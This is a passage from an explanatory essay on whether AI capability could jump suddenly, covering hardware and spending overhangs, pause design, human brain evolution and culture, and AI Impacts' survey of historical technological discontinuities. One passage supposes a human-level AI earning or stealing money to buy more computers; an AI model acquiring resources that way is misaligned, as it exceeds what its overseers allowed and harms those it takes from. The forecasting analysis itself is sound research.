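AI Impacts' reply about copying, that new software normally replaces slightly worse software, also applies to this calculation. When a new model is ready, the developer's chips are already running older ones. If the previous model did 90% as much work per chip, switching every chip to the new one would raise total output by only about 11%. AI Impacts accepted that human-level software appearing in 2018 would have spread quickly to a lot of hardware, because it would have been much better than anything running on it at the time. But in that case the software itself would already have been a jump.

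The 11% figure could be far too low if the older model needs supervision. If one person can supervise ten copies and a developer has 1,000 suitable people, it can use only 10,000 copies of the old model. A slightly better model that needs no supervision would let the developer use all 760,000 copies its chips can run, a 76-fold increase. The copies argument is most convincing when combined with a payoff threshold like this one. Even so, developers would probably first have models that let one person supervise 100 copies and then 1,000, which would spread the increase over several models.

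A separate objection is that developers buy more hardware as soon as it is worth the price. AI Impacts argued that if more hardware generally brings large gains, people will already be using very large amounts of it by the time AI reaches any given level. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* made the same point about Bostrom's argument, writing that it would be surprising if a project had reached human level with very little hardware when more was cheap and could partly make up for poor software.

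Someone who expects a jump can answer that earlier systems may have been unable to use the extra hardware. A system without the crucial insight gains little from a bigger computer, so it leaves the overhang intact, and a system with the insight is already far ahead. AI Impacts allowed that the opportunity to profit from more hardware might begin suddenly if there was a jump in something else, such as the discovery of a single key algorithm. But another commenter on the reading-group guide observed that the algorithm's sudden appearance would then need an explanation, which the overhang cannot provide. The hardware argument gives a reason to think that a sudden improvement in software would have a large effect, but it depends on the argument for a missing component for any reason to expect such an improvement.

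The same commenter considered whether a human-level AI could create its own opportunity by earning or stealing money to buy more machines. The extra money might transform a project run by nine people in a basement but would add much less to one that already had a government's budget.

### A sudden rise in spending

Hardware can also go unused for AI simply because nobody has paid for it. Andy Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, argued that this was the case when OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. He estimated that the computation to train it had cost about $5 million, and labour perhaps another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were together spending very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment. Any of them could afford $1 billion for a model 100 times larger, and cheaper computation might make it 1,000 times larger. Jones thought GPT-3 would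 prompt projects 100 times its size within months.

He considered the possible obstacles. A model 1,000 times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens of text, and he thought developers could find that much because the world's 130 million books would contain more. Generating a page would cost about $2, still cheap compared with a human writer. Chips were a more serious problem. GPT-3 had used about 500 chip-years, worth roughly 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so several companies each attempting something 100 times larger could exhaust the supply. Connecting 500,000 chips instead of 500 might also require new algorithms, which could take more than a few months to test.

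The prediction failed. Nine months later, nobody had announced a project close to 100 times GPT-3's computation. Jones admitted that persuading people with large budgets was much harder than he had thought, but he still believed the money was available.

Even if Jones had been right, the size of the jump would have depended on the trend it was compared with. He reported that the computation used for AI training was doubling every 3.5 months, mainly because of rising investment. At that rate, a hundredfold increase equals about 23 months of earlier growth and a thousandfold increase about 35 months, both far short of the ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity. Compared with computing power that doubles every two years, the same increases equal about 13 and 20 years. These figures measure computation, and the jump in capability would have depended on how much a model gains from each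 increase in computation.

### Human knowledge as an overhang

According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom also suggested that a smart AI might quickly read the whole internet and become much more capable as a result. Books, scientific papers and computer code would then be like spare hardware, in that they had accumulated before any machine could use them.

A commenter asked in reply why a human-level AI that could read so fast would not have already read most of the internet while it was gradually becoming less stupid. Developers did train LLMs on enormous quantities of text when the models were still far below human level, so each generation has used up some of this overhang.

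*Is there a culture overhang?* suggests that human knowledge could make progress slower above human level. People have shaped their culture so that other people can learn it, pass it on and recombine it. If AI learns in a similar way, it should quickly catch up with what people know, make any easy discoveries that build on it, and then find further progress harder. Its capability would therefore grow rapidly and then slow down near human level, instead of jumping there.

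Even if this objection holds, an AI might still improve suddenly by getting better at judging what it reads. An AI can absorb an entire library without being able to tell the good ideas in it from the bad ones. A modest improvement in judgement might let it learn far more from the same material, and each useful thing it learned would help it choose what to study next. The benefits would compound, as they do for a student who is only slightly more curious than a classmate but reads better books every year. Whether the AI's progress would be abrupt depends on whether judgement improves gradually, as it seems to in people.

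### Whether a pause would build up an overhang

Some opponents of a pause in AI development argue that it would create an overhang. Chip makers would keep improving their products while large training runs were forbidden, and when the ban ended someone could go straight to a much larger model. Researchers would never have had the intermediate models, from which they might have learned how to make the larger one safe.

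To see how much depends on the hardware, suppose that the computation used in the largest training run has been growing fourfold a year, and that a three-year pause begins when it equals 1 unit.

| | Largest run possible after three years | Earlier growth packed into the final step |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 64, after runs of 4 and 16 | 1 year |
| Pause, with hardware still growing fourfold a year | 64 | 3 years |
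| Pause, with hardware growing twofold a year | 8 | 1.5 years |
| Pause that also stops hardware growth | 1 | none |

A pause can make the final step bigger, but it doesn't take AI above the old trend in any of these cases, so even a complete catch-up is not a discontinuity. People would still see three years of progress arrive at once, with no chance to adjust between models. They would also have had three extra years to prepare, which supporters of a pause think is worth the bigger step.

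The second row of the table is unlikely, because demand for AI drives much of the growth in hardware. Companies order chips, build data centres and try to restart nuclear power plants because they expect to train and sell AI models. A long ban would remove some of that demand, so hardware would grow more slowly. Bostrom's account implies the same link, since he expected a surge in demand from AI to raise prices and so increase installed capacity. Developers might also be unable to use all the new hardware immediately. A commenter on Jones's essay wondered whether anyone could learn to train a model with a trillion parameters without first training one with 100 billion.

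The size of the jump after a pause depends largely on what the pause covers. If researchers kept looking for better algorithms in small experiments, their discoveries would make the jump larger. If the pause also restricted chip production, or ended by gradually raising a limit on training runs, there would be little or no jump. The overhang argument is therefore a good reason to design a pause carefully, even though it is a weak reason to reject every pause.

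Byrnes has a different reason to doubt that present efforts would delay human-level AI, although he would like it to come later. He expects the next kind of AI to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results, and he thinks regulating this work is nearly hopeless. He also notes that campaigns against AI concentrate on LLMs, which lets people working on a replacement present themselves as the campaigners' allies. If he is right, a pause limited to very large training runs could leave the chips in place while researchers kept looking for an algorithm that needs very few of them.

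### What very large clusters leave available

In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI had a cluster of about 200,000 AI chips in Memphis. Three months of training on all of them comes to 50,000 chip-years, 100 times Jones's figure for GPT-3, and each chip is many times faster than the ones in his estimate. Developers have therefore achieved roughly the thousandfold increase he thought possible, but it took about five years. Because training already happens on this scale, a company that finds an ordinary improvement to its LLMs has no large reserve of machines to use. If it could somehow take control of 100 clusters of that size, the gain in computing power would equal a little over three years of growth at fourfold a year.

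Every cluster that companies build for LLMs increases the overhang for an algorithm that needs far less hardware. If one gaming chip is enough to train a human-level AI, as Byrnes thinks it might be, the Memphis cluster alone gives an overhang of at least 200,000. He also expects the world to have enough chips by then to run hundreds of millions of copies at human speed. Tens of thousands of people or groups could train such a system from scratch, so he thinks knowing where the giant data centres are would help governments only slightly.

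The cluster's owner could also use the whole overhang for a single system. If Greenblatt's guess of 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation held for the new kind of AI, 200,000 times more computation would raise the system's capability by about 6.4 standard deviations without any new hardware. That is slightly more than the gap between skilled and strongly superhuman play in his board-game example.

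Even if the first version were as inefficient as Greenblatt expects and needed 1,000 times more computation, the Memphis cluster would still have an overhang of 200. To use up the overhang gradually, someone with a large cluster would have to try the new approach while it was still weak and keep scaling it up as it improved. Byrnes expects the approach to attract little money while it is weak.

Such neglect has some precedent. When GPT-3 appeared, a commenter on Jones's essay argued that Google Brain and DeepMind could easily have afforded similar models but did not believe that simple methods would keep improving with scale. About two years later, both had moved a long way towards scaling. If the hardware available to the largest projects grows fourfold a year, two years of neglect multiplies an overhang by 16. Byrnes's scenario requires the owners of large clusters to overlook the new approach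 until it nearly reaches human level on a handful of chips.

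## What the evolution of human intelligence shows

People who expect a jump in AI capability often argue from how human intelligence evolved. The human and chimpanzee lines separated six or seven million years ago. Human brains are now about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, a modest difference by the standards of computing, yet only humans have built anything like nuclear reactors or spacecraft. They reason that if a small change to an ape's brain added that much capability, a small change to an AI just below human level might do the same.

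*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* scales the seven million years of human evolution to the history of AI. Seven million years is about 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, and 1.4% of AI's history since the mid-1950s is about one year. The essay itself calls the comparison forced.

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees only lightly suggested a threshold, because several million years leave time for a good deal of complex adaptation. Every ancestor had to survive with the brain it had, so the change could not have been the addition of one missing part to a brain that didn't work without it. He suggested a cascade of changes, or a new ability of the brain to model and control itself. Another possibility was a change in motivation, such as greater curiosity. In that case he would expect no matching jump in AI,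 but would expect AI to be useful at an earlier stage than the evolutionary record implies.

### An enlarged primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, in a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), argues that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Her method turns brain tissue into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, which researchers then count. Human brains average 86 billion neurons, the number expected for a primate brain of that size. A rodent brain of the same weight would have only about 12 billion, because a rodent brain with ten times the neurons has 35 times the mass. Using the primate rule, she predicts that a chimpanzee brain has 28 billion neurons.

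Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, asked whether anyone knows how many neurons the human brain has. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended that estimate against criticism of the sample size and method. The argument about AI needs only the rough ratio of three to one, which a modest error in the estimate would not change.

Counting cells could miss a change in how the brain is organised. According to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and abstract thought, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. But a later study directed by Herculano-Houzel found that the region has the same share of neurons and the same relative volume in humans as in other primates, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal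 Region*. So it is still unclear whether evolution enlarged the whole brain evenly or favoured particular parts.

Fossil skulls give a rough history of the brain's growth over human evolution. Herculano-Houzel and a colleague estimated neuron numbers from the volume of the braincase, assuming that our extinct relatives followed the same scaling rule as other primates.

| Group | Estimated neurons (billions) |
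|---|---|
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | 27–35 |
| Several early *Homo* species | about 50–60 |
| *Homo erectus* | 62 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 76–90 |
| Modern humans (counted) | 86 |

The largest step in the table is less than a doubling, and gaps in the fossil record may make it look sharper than it was. Food may have determined how fast brains grew. Each billion neurons uses about 6 kilocalories a day, so the 60 billion that humans have gained since an orangutan-sized ancestor need an extra 360 kilocalories a day, which apes probably cannot get from a raw diet. Herculano-Houzel thinks cooking may have removed this limit. If so, the parallel with AI is weaker, because developers can buy more hardware as soon as it is worth the price.

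Size alone also doesn't explain why this enlargement mattered so much. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* notes that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees multiplied the number of neurons by about as much as the step from chimpanzees to humans, with far less dramatic results. Training computation for AI has grown a thousandfold since GPT-3, or about six triplings. Someone who expects one more tripling to transform AI has to explain why it would differ from the earlier ones.

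In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky also noted that brains kept expanding for millions of years. He inferred that the returns to extra processing power had not dwindled on the way to human intelligence, at least when evolution was improving the brain's design too. This is a reason to expect AI to keep improving beyond human level, but not to expect a jump when it reaches that level.

### Apes and young children

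AI Impacts said the evolutionary argument might become compelling if individual humans proved radically better than apes on particular measures of cognitive ability. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports the best-known comparison. The researchers gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not started school. Some tasks were physical, involving space, quantities and causes, and others were social, involving communication, learning from others and understanding what others see or intend.

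| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by a similar margin in both halves of the battery. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that children use these skills to acquire most of their other skills. Tomasello (2007), a member of the same team, wrote that humans differ in learning through other people and their artifacts rather than in having more individual brainpower. The team also mentioned that humans may instead specialize in understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as one example,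 because children beat the apes on three of the four causality tasks.

The equal scores on physical tasks are weak evidence that children and chimpanzees have equal general ability. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and got results largely comparable to those of apes, although a rhesus macaque's brain weighs 70 to 80 grams and a chimpanzee's about 400. If a fivefold difference in brain size barely affects the scores, equal scores cannot show that general ability is equal. The children were also toddlers, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Human adults would do far better, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of their fully grown brains from that of decades of teaching.

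### Culture as the source of the gain

The timing of human success is better evidence for culture. By the estimates above, Neanderthals already had about as many neurons as people do now, and farming, writing and science arrived long after brains had reached their present size. Most of the growth in human power therefore happened without further brain growth. Yudkowsky pointed out that artifacts suddenly became more sophisticated a few tens of thousands of years ago, when the Cro-Magnons appeared. This might reflect a late change in the brain itself, but skulls cannot show whether one occurred.

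Culture can produce a threshold of its own. Suppose each person who knows a skill tries to teach it to one other person, who learns it correctly with probability *p*. The expected number of people who ever hold the skill, including its inventor, is

1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

That is 10 people when *p* is 0.90, 20 when it is 0.95 and 100 when it is 0.99. The researcher Richard Ngo used the increase from 0.90 to 0.95 in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* to show how a small gain in copying accuracy could greatly speed up the accumulation of knowledge. The effect is sharper when each teacher has slightly more than one pupil. With an average of 1.1 pupils, raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the average number of successful pupils per teacher from 0.99 to about 1.05, so a skill that would have slowly died out spreads instead.

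The main dispute is whether AI has a similar threshold ahead of it. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that the human leap had causes specific to evolution. The animals in each generation go through many billions of learning steps, but what they learn is lost when they die, and only slight changes in the mix of genes pass to the next generation. Culture let humans keep what earlier generations had learned. Language models already learn from the written part of that knowledge, so most of this gain cannot arrive suddenly later in AI development.

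A reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, doubts that human ancestors left such a valuable way of passing on knowledge unused. They probably passed on as much as was worth passing on, until some other change made learning from others more valuable. Culture then began a second evolutionary search, which ran across many brains at once and continued after those people died. If that is right, AI could go through a comparable change. Much of what an AI agent works out during a task is lost unless the agent leaves notes or its developers train on the record. A large improvement in how AIs keep and share such discoveries might speed up progress considerably. This would first change the rate of progress, and would cause a jump in capability only if the new knowledge built up very quickly.

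The cultural explanation still requires individual ability, since an animal must be able to learn from a culture to benefit from it. Yudkowsky noted in *Hard Takeoff* that four chimpanzees cannot replace one human, though their combined brain size is about the same. But the difference in ability that lets a person join a culture might be small, and culture might account for most of humans' advantage over chimpanzees.

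### What natural selection favoured

Christiano's answer to the evolutionary argument applies whichever explanation is right. He argues that natural selection did not favour science, technology or the accumulation of culture in chimpanzees, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these could go unused. Selection also works mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation even when their group gains a lot. A trait can change abruptly once selection starts to favour it. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems all along, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

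*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares the chimpanzee to a company that keeps improving its products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but a company that cared about profit would not have waited. AI Impacts inferred that someone who aimed at human-like success from the start could probably build agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that were human-like but somewhat worse.

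Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he accepted that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for generality, and that GPT-3 was already more general, in a shallow way, than an animal at a similar stage. But he said that a different process need not be smooth. He argued that natural selection adds few genes at a time, yet humans gained abilities that carry over to many new fields, so there must be designs in which a small addition opens up many fields at once. He asked where there was a primate that could drive a car with only ten times the human accident rate.

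That reply shows that such designs are possible, which Christiano can accept, but not that developers would reach one before building weaker systems that were useful in many fields. An ape with a crude talent for engineering gets no extra food or offspring from it, whereas a company with a crude AI engineer can sell its services and pay for a better one.

Ngo estimated a 45% chance that the main explanation was Christiano's, that selection did not directly favour advanced cultural skills in other species. He gave a 40% chance that such skills were of little use until a species' other abilities were near human level, and a 15% chance that they were too complex to evolve before then. Either of the last two explanations, which total 55%, would leave room for AI to improve suddenly once its other abilities were in place, so by his rough estimate the evidence was close to evenly split.

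He also doubted that developers would avoid evolution's oversights. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. Developers also design only the broad outline of modern AI, and training determines the rest. If they train on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that other skills follow, they may be selecting for the wrong thing, much as evolution did. A commenter in *Are there simple changes to chimps* agreed that simple improvements to chimpanzees probably existed, but said the important question is whether people would fail to find the equivalents in AI. Companies that test and sell their models in many fields have a good chance of noticing a useful skill while it is weak, though they could miss one that has no weak form.

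### Differences among people

Wei Dai argued that von Neumann's brain was so similar to an ordinary professor's that a few tweaks might greatly improve an AI. This argument does not rely on the long evolutionary record. Dai added that von Neumann's brain could not have contained separate improvements to many different modules.

Brains with similar architecture can still differ in many small ways. If ability depended on 10,000 genetic variants, each equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable and each with the same tiny effect, the average person would have 5,000 favourable ones, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone four standard deviations above average, about one person in 30,000, would have 5,200. The net difference is only 200 variants, 2% of the total, but no handful of them would account for the gap. An engineer trying to copy the improvement might need hundreds of small changes,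 each barely noticeable.

Differences in achievement can also exaggerate differences in ability. A mathematician who is slightly quicker than her rivals may prove an important theorem first and get all the credit, and early success brings better colleagues and harder problems. *Missing gear for intelligence* cites Kanzi, an ape much cleverer than his peers, as a parallel case, but Kanzi grew up among human trainers, so his talent is hard to separate from his education.

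People exist at every level of ability between an ordinary professor and von Neumann, which is evidence against a sharp threshold within the human range. But the variation also suggests that the range may span only small differences in design. An AI improving at a steady pace could then go from the level of an average researcher to that of the best quickly enough to surprise nearly everyone.

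## How often past technologies jumped

Unlike human evolution, which is a single case, the history of technology offers many cases, often with dates and measurements. A jump in AI needs no special explanation if most technologies have jumped at some point, but if few have, anyone who expects one has to explain what makes AI different. From about 2015 to 2020, AI Impacts studied how often technologies had jumped, and much of the later argument is about how to interpret its results.

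### The search for jumps

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped by asking people on Facebook and Quora, searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt turns, and offering rewards of $50 to $500, according to Discover, for a strong example. The researchers then looked for data on quantities that each technology should have affected. If someone told them that fishing hooks had become much stronger in 1997, for example, they might look up the strength of hooks, their yearly cost or the number of fish one hook could catch. They often had to use whatever data existed, and they never finished investigating about fifty of the suggestions.

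AI Impacts ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. They sorted the jumps in each trend by the ten-year and hundred-year thresholds, and a researcher judged which ones were robust. This judgement matters for trends like book production, where the data are noisy and have only one point every fifty or a hundred years, so a point a century ahead of the best-guess curve is not unusual. They measured such a jump after the invention of the printing press but did not call it robust.

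| Discontinuities | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| All (at least 10 years) | 88 | 20 (53%) |
| Large (at least 100 years) | 39 | 15 (39%) |
| Robust | 20 | 16 (42%) |
| Robust and large | 14 | 12 (32%) |

One event can appear in several trends. The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, and the 14 that were both robust and large came from only ten.

AI Impacts treats its percentages, including the figure of a third, as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. People suggested these cases because they thought a jump had happened, and the researchers then gave priority to the most promising ones. The bound is loose partly because the group studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside those periods.

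In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020), one of the investigation's main authors, expected further checking to change the list of ten events by no more than about three additions or removals. She also came to think that large jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common. She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed, but the group later found many where it had not particularly been looking.

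| Event | Year | Record it broke | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | about 8,500 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Largest ship | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Highest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
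| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | about 130 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per unit weight | about 7,000 |
| R-7 missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

### Fast progress hidden behind a threshold

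Four of the ten events concern crossing the Atlantic because a vehicle can't compete at all until its range is long enough to cross the ocean.

The record average speed of passenger ships crossing the Atlantic rose from about 11 knots in 1841 to 26 in 1909, or 0.22 knots a year. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic in a modified bomber at 106 knots. At their earlier rate of improvement, ships would have needed about 360 years to gain the extra 80 knots. Only about ten years had passed since 1909, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the flight 351 years ahead of the trend.

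Aircraft had been getting faster for 16 years, however, without affecting the Atlantic record, because none could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so nonstop. The Wright brothers' 1903 machine could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. Grace calculated that if it had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. When an aircraft finally made the nonstop flight, the record reflected all 16 years of progress in speed at once. The first crossing in several hops, a few weeks earlier, took more than ten days.

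The missile is an even purer case, because physics ties its range to its speed. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone. On a flat Earth without air, a missile launched at the best angle has

average speed over the ground = √(g × distance ÷ 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second per second. For a crossing of 2,600 kilometres, this gives about 3,600 metres per second, or 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in the weapons record had managed 288. A missile would therefore either fall into the sea or cross at more than 20 times the old record, however gradually rockets were improving. The Soviet R-7 of 1957 travelled at roughly 10,000 knots.

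Grace noted that someone watching rocket speeds could have forecast this jump. AI could produce a similar jump if agents became very fast at each step of a project while still making too many mistakes to finish it alone. Tracking the agents' speed and reliability separately would give some warning.

### Nuclear weapons

The jump in explosives came from nuclear weapons. Early gunpowder had 0.5 times the energy of TNT per unit weight, and by 1942 explosives had reached 1.85 times, a 3.7-fold increase in about 1,140 years. Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945, reached about 4,500 times, a further increase of about 2,400-fold. At the earlier exponential rate, that gain would have taken 6,800 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives more than 3,000 years under the other fits it considered.

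AI Impacts thought the size of this jump had more to do with the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy than with the chain reaction. There are very few intermediate steps for a technology that moves from one energy source to the other. People often attribute the jump to the chain reaction, which needs a critical mass of material and so makes a very small nuclear bomb impractical.

Timing also mattered. The United States tried to build an atomic bomb almost as soon as it realised one was feasible, and AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* infers that physicists discovered the possibility only after it was already worth paying for. The Manhattan Project then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than earlier research on explosives. The case therefore combines new physics, a late discovery and a sudden rise in spending, and one example is not enough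 to tell how much each contributed.

The first nuclear bombs had no clear cost advantage over conventional explosives. In 2014 dollars, building one more Fat Man cost roughly $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and the same energy from ammonium nitrate cost about $5,600. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the nine bombs built by 1946 raises the nuclear figure to $111,000 per ton. The conventional figures are too low for a fair comparison because they cover only the explosive, but the data still show no sign of a leap in value for money. A very rough estimate for a 2013 American plan is $400 per ton, so nuclear explosives did eventually become cheap.

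### Superconductors, and what follows a jump

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Between 1911 and 1986, the highest such temperature rose from 4 to 35 kelvin, an average of 0.41 kelvin a year. Physicists had thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found superconductivity in a ceramic containing copper and oxygen, and within a year a related material, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, reached 93 kelvin. That 58-kelvin increase would have taken 141 years at the earlier rate but took one, a discontinuity of 140 years.

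AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* also found a marked increase in the rate of progress, from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. The first of the new ceramics was only modestly ahead of the trend, but it gave researchers a new family of materials to search, and that search produced the large jump.

At ordinary pressure, progress slowed again after the record reached 133 kelvin in 1993. That record stood for over thirty years. Conover (2026), in *When the pressure's off, this superconductor appears to break records*, reported that researchers had reached 151 kelvin by squeezing a copper-based material in a diamond press and then quickly releasing the pressure. The record therefore rose 18 kelvin in 33 years, or 0.55 kelvin a year, close to the rate before 1986.

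The height of the tallest structures followed a similar course. It took thousands of years to grow from 5 to 13 metres. The Pyramid of Djoser then reached 62.5 metres, and about a century later the Egyptians built a pyramid of 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

Grace suspected that jumps usually signal faster progress to come. She counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress had changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. Some of the connection probably comes from the method. AI Impacts kept using the old rate until it had seen two surprising points in a row, so the first point of a faster period is likely to count as a jump. The trends for superconductors and pyramids suggest that the faster period may be short.

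The rate of progress can also change sharply without any large jump. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the land speed record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising by 164. But the new records came so close together that none was more than ten years ahead of the straight-line trend through the whole history.

### Size jumps more often than performance

AI Impacts sorted its trends by what they measured. A "feature" is one desirable quality of a thing, such as the size of a ship. A "performance" measure, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day, is close to the purpose of the whole activity.

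| What the trend measured | Trends | With a jump of at least 10 years | With a jump of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 13 (81%) | 11 (69%) |
| Technical features, such as the brightness of a light | 8 | 4 (50%) | 3 (38%) |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 (33%) | 0 |
| Everything else | 8 | 1 (13%) | 1 (13%) |

A likely reason is that a determined builder can push one feature very far by giving up others. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel made the *Great Eastern* about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and on many measures of size no one built a larger one for forty years. But its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years before selling it to lay telegraph cable. The Paris Gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away, but it fired a small payload, wore out its barrel quickly and could hit nothing smaller than a city. The German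 army wanted to frighten Parisians, and Grace suggested that such a gun might have been feasible for some time without being worth building.

Whether a technology counts as a jump can depend on the exact feature measured. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858, which worked for about a month, took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message. A ship took more than a week, so the cable was far faster for short messages but slower for those longer than about 1,400 words.

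The contrast between features and performance is only suggestive, because there are only six performance trends and the table includes jumps that AI Impacts did not consider robust. Ships and tall structures account for more than half of the 73 discontinuities in product features. The group also found no jumps in three measures of overall value for money, but such measures are hard to reconstruct, so it could have missed some.

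If the pattern holds, jumps should be more common in an AI system's score on one narrow test than in its usefulness across many kinds of work. A developer can put extra effort into a single test, as Brunel did with ship size. General ability at intellectual work is much closer to the overall goal of AI development, so the historical record gives less reason to expect a jump in it.

### Chess and image recognition

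Two of the trends concern AI, and neither contains a jump of ten years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. The best program's rating rose steadily from 1984 to 2018, except for one visible jump in 2007–08, when the association introduced faster computers and a much stronger program, Rybka 3, took the lead. Rating lists that had not changed their hardware also showed a large jump, so both causes probably contributed.

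The chess result is directly relevant to jumps around human level, because programs overtook the best human players during those years. The ratings show nothing unusual in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, although the event seemed sudden to many people who watched it. But a chess program does only one thing, so its smooth progress is weak evidence of what happens when separate abilities start working together.

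The image-recognition test is much weaker. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet entered ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling pictures. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every team in the previous two years had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three years ahead of the trend in the error rate, four years ahead on a logarithmic scale and six years ahead using the reciprocal of the error rate.

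The contest was only two years old, so the trend consisted of a single step from 2010 to 2011. AI Impacts called its shape "entirely ambiguous". If 2011 had been an unusually good year, AlexNet would look less impressive than it was. The plain error rate also cannot fall below zero. A drop of about nine percentage points counted as four years of progress, so even a program that made no mistakes would have come out only about ten years ahead, barely enough to count as a moderate discontinuity. AlexNet was not a proven jump, but the data cannot show that progress was smooth.

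Several other famous inventions also left no clear jump. Penicillin did not bring American syphilis deaths down more than ten years ahead of trend, partly because an earlier drug already worked and differed mainly in being much more unpleasant to take. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, but AI Impacts had little confidence in the data. The printing press changed the growth rate of book production more clearly than the level. Western Europe's output had been doubling every 104 years and began doubling every 43.

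### A sample that nobody chose for its jumps

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from a Wikipedia list of histories of technologies, which its editors had presumably compiled without thinking about jumps. He took 50 entries, including candle making, condoms and perpetual motion machines, and read mostly the Wikipedia article on each. He judged that 19 of the technologies had jumped at some point, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. The big jumps included aviation, printing, aluminium, radar and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA.

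This sample is broader than AI Impacts' but much less exact. Sempere did not measure years of progress, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. Commenters objected to one of his 12, the transistor. He had pointed to the MOSFET, the type that made integrated circuits possible, but they noted that it was at first slower and less reliable than its predecessor. They also noted that computing power per dollar grew at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959.

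To compare his results with AI Impacts', Sempere guessed that about a third of his 12 plausible big jumps would prove large and robust if someone examined them closely. That would be 4 technologies out of 50, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%. A member of AI Impacts checked the guess against the technologies that both had studied. AI Impacts had found large, robust discontinuities in three of the seven that Sempere listed as plausible big jumps. At that rate, five of his 12 would qualify instead of four.

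The same researcher worried about comparing categories of very different breadth. A field like robotics contains so many technologies that at least one has probably jumped at some point, even if jumps are rare. AI is also a broad field. A jump in diagnosing cancer would count as a jump in AI but would have little to do with human-level AI, whereas a jump in predicting world politics might be more worrying.

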